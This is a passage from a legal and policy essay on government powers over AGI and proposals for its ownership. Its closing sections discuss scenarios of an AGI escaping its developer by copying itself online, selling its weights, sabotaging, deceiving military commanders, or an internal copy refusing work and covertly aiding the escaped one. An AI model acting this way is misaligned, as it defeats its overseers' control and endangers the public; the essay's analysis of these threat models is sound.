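The company would probably receive no money for lost sales. In Mitchell Arms v. United States (1993), the Federal Circuit refused to compensate a gun importer after the government cancelled its import permits. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the usual court review of government agencies. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded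 its powers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Early access to new models

Ten days before Anthropic received the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones qualify.

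The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a system anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

The government's next intervention resembled licensing. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the wider release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that the export controls now serve as an implicit threat to every developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes the programme as involuntary licensing.

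The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or whether a company that joins may still share its models with other governments. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. An administration could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, and Conner imagines it giving one political party early access before an election.

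"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of how OpenAI released GPT-5.6, but no law requires a license. A company could refuse the government's request and release its model to Americans, and the government would have to find some other power to stop it.

### The NSA and cryptography research

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods.

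The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it. It was unclear whether all of them had paused. In their statement, the companies don't mention a pause, and they argue that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

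If officials did ask for a pause, they probably couldn't have enforced it. The government can generally classify only information it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because federal law restricts that information even if a private researcher works it out alone. An order forbidding a company to publish its mathematics would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. But a company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason to agree to a pause.

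### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The government has more power over a researcher who applies for a patent. In 1978, on the NSA's advice, the patent office ordered the computer scientist George Davida to keep his encryption device secret. It withdrew the order within months, after he and his university objected publicly.

Under 35 U.S.C. § 181, the patent office lets defence agencies see applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime the order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. An applicant who discloses the invention anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in 2022.

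The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for the damage the order causes. If the agency's offer is too low, the applicant can take up to 75% of it and sue for the rest. It may be hard to prove how much money an unpublished invention would have made.

Ana's company could avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent, since the law covers only inventions in patent applications. An order on her training method would stop the company from disclosing the method, but it would not stop the company from running the AGI it had trained that way.

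### Patented and federally funded inventions

If Ana's company obtains a patent on her method, it can't stop the US government from using it. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the company can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The government doesn't have to negotiate first or declare an emergency. It can also authorise a contractor to use the method on its behalf, so a rival laboratory could use it to build a model for the Pentagon. A similar rule applies to copyright.

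Threatening to override a patent can be effective on its own. After someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, the US health secretary suggested that he might override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer roughly halved the price it charged the government.

The government has extra rights in inventions it helped pay for. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or company can usually keep an invention it made with federal money, but the government gets a free, permanent, non-exclusive licence. The funding agency can also "march in" and make the owner license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms, for instance if the owner isn't bringing it into use or isn't meeting a health or safety need. No agency used this power in the Act's first four decades.

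Private investors pay for most frontier models, so these rights would rarely cover a whole AGI, but they might cover part of one. If a federal grant paid for the optimiser Ana invented during her doctorate, the government could use it, or have others use it on its behalf, without paying anyone.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept orders that promote national defence and fill them ahead of other work. The company receives its normal price. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A company that breaks another contract to comply isn't liable for damages. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have kept widening what counts as national defence. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews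 them, so a company would first check that they were still in force.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, a requirement that Trump cancelled in January 2025. In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Act much more aggressively, against Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until the end of the week to agree. By that Friday, Lawfare reported, he had apparently dropped the threat. He instead designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company vowed to challenge the designation in court.

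No court decided whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the answer depends on what the government demands. An order for a model that Anthropic already sold, without the contractual restrictions, would have been fairly close to an ordinary purchase. It would have been harder to justify ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, because the Act's regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply.

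The Act originally let the president seize property as well, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953.

### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Copyright and patents may not protect an AGI's weights and training methods, so the company's right to compensation could depend on whether a trade secret is property.

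The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property protected by the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research on the safety of its pesticides before it could sell them. The company said this research had cost more than $23.6 million. The agency could use the results to assess competitors' products and could publish some of them, which Monsanto argued was a taking of its trade secrets. The Court agreed that the secrets, though intangible, were property under state law. The right to keep others out is central to such property, so the owner loses the property once the government publishes the secret.

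However, Monsanto could claim compensation for only some of its research, depending on the law in force when it submitted each piece. From 1972 to 1978, the statute let companies mark material as a trade secret and guaranteed its protection, so Monsanto was entitled to compensation if the agency broke that guarantee. There was no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978, the statute explicitly allowed the agency to use and disclose the research, and Monsanto had chosen to submit it on those terms in return for permission to sell pesticides.

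An AI company that shows officials an unreleased model should get a written promise of confidentiality. The June 2026 executive order calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A signed agreement with the agency would be much stronger evidence that the government had promised confidentiality.

Congress might try to avoid paying by making disclosure a condition of releasing any powerful model, as it did with pesticides after 1978. Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015) could help the company resist. The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and argued that they had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Supreme Court held that selling raisins wasn't a special benefit for which the government could demand property. Selling a chatbot may be more like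 selling raisins, but selling an AGI that could help someone make a weapon seems more like selling a dangerous pesticide.

### If a company tells the government it has an AGI

Suppose Ana's company tells the government in January 2027 that it has an AGI and plans to release it in March. Officials might want the company to withhold it, share it or hand it over.

The US government would probably first ask the company to withhold the AGI, then send an export control letter if it refused. The company could argue that answering a foreigner's questions isn't an export. It could also check its customers' nationality and sell only to Americans. A court might treat a ban on publishing the weights as a restriction on speech, though Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

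Export law wouldn't stop the company from using the AGI on its own premises, for example to design a successor, as long as no foreign employee had access. No general federal statute clearly lets the president forbid such internal use, so officials who thought the AGI was dangerous even inside the company would probably need a new law to stop this use.

If the government wanted to use the AGI, it could buy access or place a priority order under the Defense Production Act. The company would have little basis to object if it already sold similar access to other customers. It could more easily contest an order for a copy of the weights, since it doesn't sell copies. With its own copy, the NSA could run the AGI without telling the company.

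The government would find it hardest to take the AGI away from the company. During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952) that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution. An old law on military conscription lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but it would be hard to argue that a file of weights is a plant. The company could ask a judge to block a seizure that no statute allowed. If Congress authorised one, as some proposals for public ownership would require, the company could probably sue only for money.

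Compensation for taking an AGI would normally be its market price, which could be very high. OpenAI is valued at $852 billion, close to what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. Taking a copy would cost much less if the company could keep selling the original, because courts base compensation on what the owner loses, not what the government gains. If officials banned the AGI's release to lower the price before taking it, courts would usually ignore the fall in value because the government's own plan to take the property had caused it.

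Even then, the government couldn't force Ana to work for it, so it would have to persuade her and her colleagues to stay.

### Britain and China

The British government can intervene in more transactions. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block acquisitions of companies or assets, including intellectual property, that would threaten national security. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They might use the same power to stop DeepMind from licensing an AGI to a foreign buyer.

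Britain also has secrecy rules for patent applications, and lets the government use patented inventions if it pays. In a serious emergency, ministers can make temporary regulations to requisition property "with or without compensation". Parliament can also nationalise a company by statute. The owners of a working AGI would have a far better claim to compensation than the shareholders of Northern Rock, a failed bank nationalised in 2008. An independent valuer decided that those shareholders should get nothing, because the bank would have been worthless without public support.

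The Chinese state can restrict a company's technology without taking over the company. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed official permission to sell TikTok with its recommendation algorithm. Chinese developers must also pass a security assessment before offering certain AI services to the public.

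China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist with state intelligence work. The constitution promises compensation for property that the state takes in the public interest, but a Chinese company would be much less likely than an American one to win a case against its government over national security. A Chinese company could legally own its AGI but be unable to refuse officials who asked for a copy.

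## Proposals for a different owner

Under current law, the AGI that Ana's team builds would belong to their employer. Some politicians and researchers have proposed spreading the company's shares around the world, giving the public half of them, or letting an AGI own property and perhaps itself.

### Whether a company should own an AGI

Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the public has a claim to AI because AI learned from the public's work. In June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give Americans half of the largest AI companies. In the bill's opening findings, he describes AI as "a public resource" that gets its value from generations of books, songs, code and conversations, and accuses a few "oligarchs" of essentially stealing that work. He also objects to a handful of executives deciding how AI will change everyone else's lives.

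His first argument doesn't fully support his proposal. Writers don't normally own what readers do with their ideas, and they can already sue a company that has infringed their copyright. Models also learn from text written all over the world, so the argument doesn't justify giving a share only to Americans.

The argument about power is stronger. An AGI could affect billions of people who own no shares in the company and can't vote out its directors. Defenders of corporate ownership reply that governments can regulate and tax a company without owning it. That works only if regulators can keep up, which would be difficult if a much more capable model appeared every few months.

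The main reason to leave an AGI with the company is that somebody has to pay to develop it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts AI-related investment in 2026 at more than $1 trillion worldwide. Investors accept the risk because they expect a share of the profits, and a law that took away every successful model would leave them with only the failures. This argument is weaker once an AGI exists and investors have spent the money, but the company would still need more money to build the next one.

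Corporate ownership also gives an injured person somebody to sue. If an AGI belonged to nobody or to itself, a victim would first have to find out who was responsible for it. But a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and its shareholders normally lose only what they invested.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested making AI companies pay extra for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. They would owe (M + H) × F<sup>N</sup>, where H is the harm, M is a fixed sum, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed, such as deliberate deception or self-improvement. If F is two and three warning signs contributed, a company would owe 8 × (M + H). A rule like this works only if the owner has the money or insurance to pay.

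Finally, company law already establishes who can sign a company's contracts, inspect its accounts and dismiss its managers. A new institution would have to settle all of this while an AGI was being built, possibly within months.

### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping corporate ownership but letting people and governments worldwide buy shares. The company would normally be listed on a stock exchange, and its home government would still regulate it. He thinks the present situation already roughly resembles this model. OpenAI and Anthropic moved closer to it in 2026 when they filed confidentially for stock market listings.

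In his example, every share earns the same profit, but Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, and founders might receive some of Class C. He suggests that foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares up to a high limit per country, such as 20%.

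Small changes in these numbers could greatly affect who controls the company. If it issued 900,000 Class A shares, 99,000 Class B and 1,000 Class C, the Class C holders would receive 0.1% of the profits but cast 35% of the votes. A 20% limit on shares therefore wouldn't limit a country's power much unless it also applied to votes.

Foreign investors would need to trust the United States not to seize the company. Bostrom suggests treaties and public pledges against nationalisation, and keeping some data centres and copies of the weights abroad. Several countries could also hold cryptographic keys, and the American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending a signal, so two-thirds of them acting together might be able to shut the company down. All this would need the US government's agreement, since export controls could stop the company from sending its weights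 abroad.

He argues that his model would be fairer to the world than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from zero (everyone has the same) to one (one person has everything). He estimates 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally, and 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership.

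That comparison favours his model less than it appears to, because it assumes that ownership of an AGI company would be distributed like stock ownership in general. Founders and early investors own large parts of today's AI companies. Most people in poor countries would own nothing under either arrangement, though he points out that their governments or charities could buy shares for them.

When the paper appeared online, one reader objected that the plan would reward founders and early investors for making human extinction more likely. This reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, and by the time of the discussion the company was planning to raise money at $170 billion. Bostrom replied that society should be reluctant to confiscate money from people who had invested under the existing rules. He did not object to higher taxes on enormous gains, such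 as an extra 10% on income above $1 trillion, as long as the total rate stayed well below 100%.

Another reader thought that nobody would trust a promise from the US government under President Trump. Bostrom answered that foreigners were still buying American assets, which suggested that they trusted American property law more than other American commitments. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made this reply less convincing. The government didn't take anyone's shares, but for more than two weeks it stopped the company from selling its best products.

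Others complained that the model does nothing to prevent a company, or the AGI itself, from trying to take over the world. Bostrom said that every plan for building AGI has this problem, and that under his, at least, both the company and its government would have to approve a risky step, while a government project would need only the government's approval. A researcher who favours an international halt replied that stopping development would deal with the danger directly. Bostrom accepted that his model isn't for people who want to stop AGI, but he considers a halt less likely than success in making AI safe.

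Ana's employer would still own her work under this model. Her shares would be easier to sell, and her citizenship might determine which class she could buy. Ben would still lose his training method to his employer, though he could buy its stock. Chloe might benefit most. A company preparing to sell shares worldwide would want clear title to its patents, so it might pay her more for her missing signature.

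### Public stakes in AI companies

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill would make the public a shareholder in any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI models above a certain size, AI data centres, the chips and other equipment for them, or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue enough new stock to give the government half of every class of its shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a centre-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would create another 100 for the government. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company.

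A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares. The president would choose its members from lists provided by congressional leaders, with the Senate's approval, and no more than four could belong to one party. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block most proposals but would need another shareholder's support to pass its own. It would also appoint representatives to each company's board, and these representatives could put public safety or workers' welfare above profit without being liable to shareholders.

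The government would receive half of every class of stock, apparently including the special stock that OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust use to choose directors. The Foundation could then no longer appoint OpenAI's board by itself.

Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that an annual payout of 5% of the fund would give every American more than $1,000. That would cost about $350 billion a year. To fund this without selling shares, the government would need the companies to pay $700 billion a year in dividends, half of which would go to their other shareholders. Companies that are spending their cash on data centres are unlikely to do that soon.

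Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69% of respondents supported making AI companies hand over half their stock. But according to Fortune (2026), Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge it under the Constitution. They would probably argue that the bill takes property without compensation, or that it imposes a direct tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population.

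Other proposals are smaller and voluntary. Sam Altman suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to American public funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that President Trump had talked about making the public "a partner with the companies", but by July his administration hadn't said how large the stakes would be or how it would use them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion.

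A government that owns part of an AI company has a reason to want the company to grow, even if the government should be restraining it. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them and can prosecute them. Leddy also reports DeHaven's view, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, that the funds in Norway and Alaska are poor precedents because they hold income from resources those governments already owned or controlled. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation.

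Sanders would answer that the public needs votes as well as money. Roll Call (2026) quotes him as wanting to give people "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI. A 5% stake would give the government a financial interest in the companies' success without enough votes to stop them. A tax on profits seems better if the aim is only to share the money. To gain control, the government could ask for a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions and needn't carry a large share of the profits. It obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel.

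The Sanders bill wouldn't change who owned Ana's inventions, but it would make her poorer if she held company stock. The new shares would reduce the value of a $2 million holding to about $1 million, other things being equal. Each time the company gave her more stock, it would have to give the government the same amount. The same would apply if it paid Chloe in stock.

If the company had other businesses, it would have to separate them from its AI business. Its lawyers would have 90 days to complete the separation and move thousands of patents and employment agreements to the right company, and they might discover Chloe's missing signature while doing so. If Ben resigned and founded a start-up, it would be exempt until its AI receipts passed $200 million a year. He and his investors would then have to give up half of the start-up.

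### An AI that owns property

An AGI could also own property. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues that this would make AIs less likely to rob or kill people. He would let AIs earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own assets such as land and shares. He would give these rights only to AIs with lasting goals of their own, which he didn't think Claude Opus 4.5 had. People could own the companies that make such AIs, but not the AIs themselves.

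Assadi expects AIs with property to want a legal system that protects it. If they took everything humans owned, weaker AIs would have to worry that stronger ones would do the same to them. Even the most capable AI would expect a better model to replace it eventually, and would want to keep its savings afterward. He compares humans to the people of Alaska, whose property he values at around $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and divide that property among themselves, but everyone would then wonder whose property would be taken next.

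Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have property rights, but they expect AIs to keep needing human workers. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on that need, and in his version people might do no useful work and live on their investments.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, doubted that AIs would see humans as a precedent. He suggested they might decide that it was safe to take property from unproductive owners as long as they left productive ones alone. Assadi replied that AIs that are productive today will later become obsolete. Filan then pointed out that powerful AIs would gain more from robbing weaker ones than Americans would from robbing Alaska, because they could run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could strike, or destroy the computers before anyone captured them.

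Assadi also cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by 80% after the government confiscated most land and factories. There was also a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't explain the whole fall. In a counterexample to his argument, British settlers took nearly all the land of the Aboriginal Tasmanians while continuing to respect one another's property. AIs might likewise maintain strict property rights among themselves and ignore ours.

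A company would also have less reason to build an AGI that it couldn't own. Assadi suggested letting the company keep a share of the AI's earnings, or training the AI to give its wages to its maker. Filan objected that anyone who could reliably train an AI to do that could also train it not to harm people, and wouldn't need to give it property rights to protect them. Assadi answered that later AIs might gradually stop sharing the goals of the first ones. He added that if it proved hard to train AIs to share their wages, companies would build fewer of them, which would be good if they were also hard to make safe.

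His proposal seems more useful as an addition to other safeguards than as a replacement. It might encourage an AI already inclined to trade, but it would do little to stop one that expected to become more powerful than all other AIs combined.

American law is moving in the opposite direction. Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, and make people responsible for the harm their AI causes. California has no such statute, but its courts don't treat software as a person either.

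A limited liability company may offer a way round the general rule. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set one up, write an operating agreement that requires it to follow an AI's decisions, and then give up their membership. The company would own the property, but the AI would control it. Courts haven't endorsed this, and many states dissolve such a company if it has no members for long.

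If an AGI could own itself, Ana's invention agreement couldn't give it to her employer. The company would keep its code, patents and chips, and might get a share of the AGI's earnings, but Ana's stock would probably be worth less. Neither Ben nor his employer would own an AGI he built at home, although they could still argue over the training method. Chloe could sell the AGI a licence if it wanted to use the patented method to train a successor.

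### An AGI outside its owner's control

An AGI might take property before the law allows it to own any. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagine that a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion training an AGI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha has far more money and computers than the escaped copy, but the copy has Alice's weights, which are among Alpha's most valuable assets.

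They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. The employee has a ten-thousandth of the fund's money, and even if their wealth doubled relative to the fund's every year, they would need about 13 years to catch up. But an employee who knows the fund's secret trading strategies may leave with something closer to a tenth of its value, because other funds would pay for those strategies.

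Alice could likewise sell a copy of itself to Alpha's competitor, Beta. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice would be worth $1 trillion to $3 trillion, that competition would halve the profits, and that Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that Beta would pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion, though these assumptions seem to give at most $750 billion. If AGI did most of the world's work, Alice's knowledge could be worth a noticeable share of the world economy.

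Some readers thought the price estimate was too high. Ben Pace pointed out that two sellers of the same product may undercut each other until they make almost no profit, and Xu said he wasn't sure what would happen. Another reader, Hoagy, criticised the hedge fund comparison, arguing that if the fund earned 5% a year and the employee 10%, the employee would take nearly 200 years to catch up.

Donald Hobson objected to measuring Alice's power in money, since an AGI could steal from a company, sabotage it or trick American military commanders into firing nuclear weapons at targets it had chosen. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, and added that the copy still inside Alpha might refuse to work or secretly help the one that had escaped. He compared Alice to the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated much larger empires with a few hundred men. These objections imply that the escape would be more dangerous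 than the original argument suggests. The estimate of Alice's price is still useful because it shows that an escaped AGI might not need to steal or fight to become rich, since it could find willing buyers.

Alpha would keep its legal rights after the escape. Alice couldn't own anything under current American law, and Alpha could sue Beta for knowingly buying a stolen trade secret. But Beta might be in a country whose courts wouldn't help, and Alpha would lose the secret if Alice published its own weights. Assadi's plan would work only if Alice valued a secure place in the legal economy more than what it could get outside that economy.

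If Ana's AGI escaped, she would have no better claim to the copy than she had to the original, and her shares would probably fall. An escaped AGI could sell Ben's training method to his employer's competitors. Chloe could still license her patent, but a competitor that had bought a finished model might not need the patented method until it wanted to train another one.
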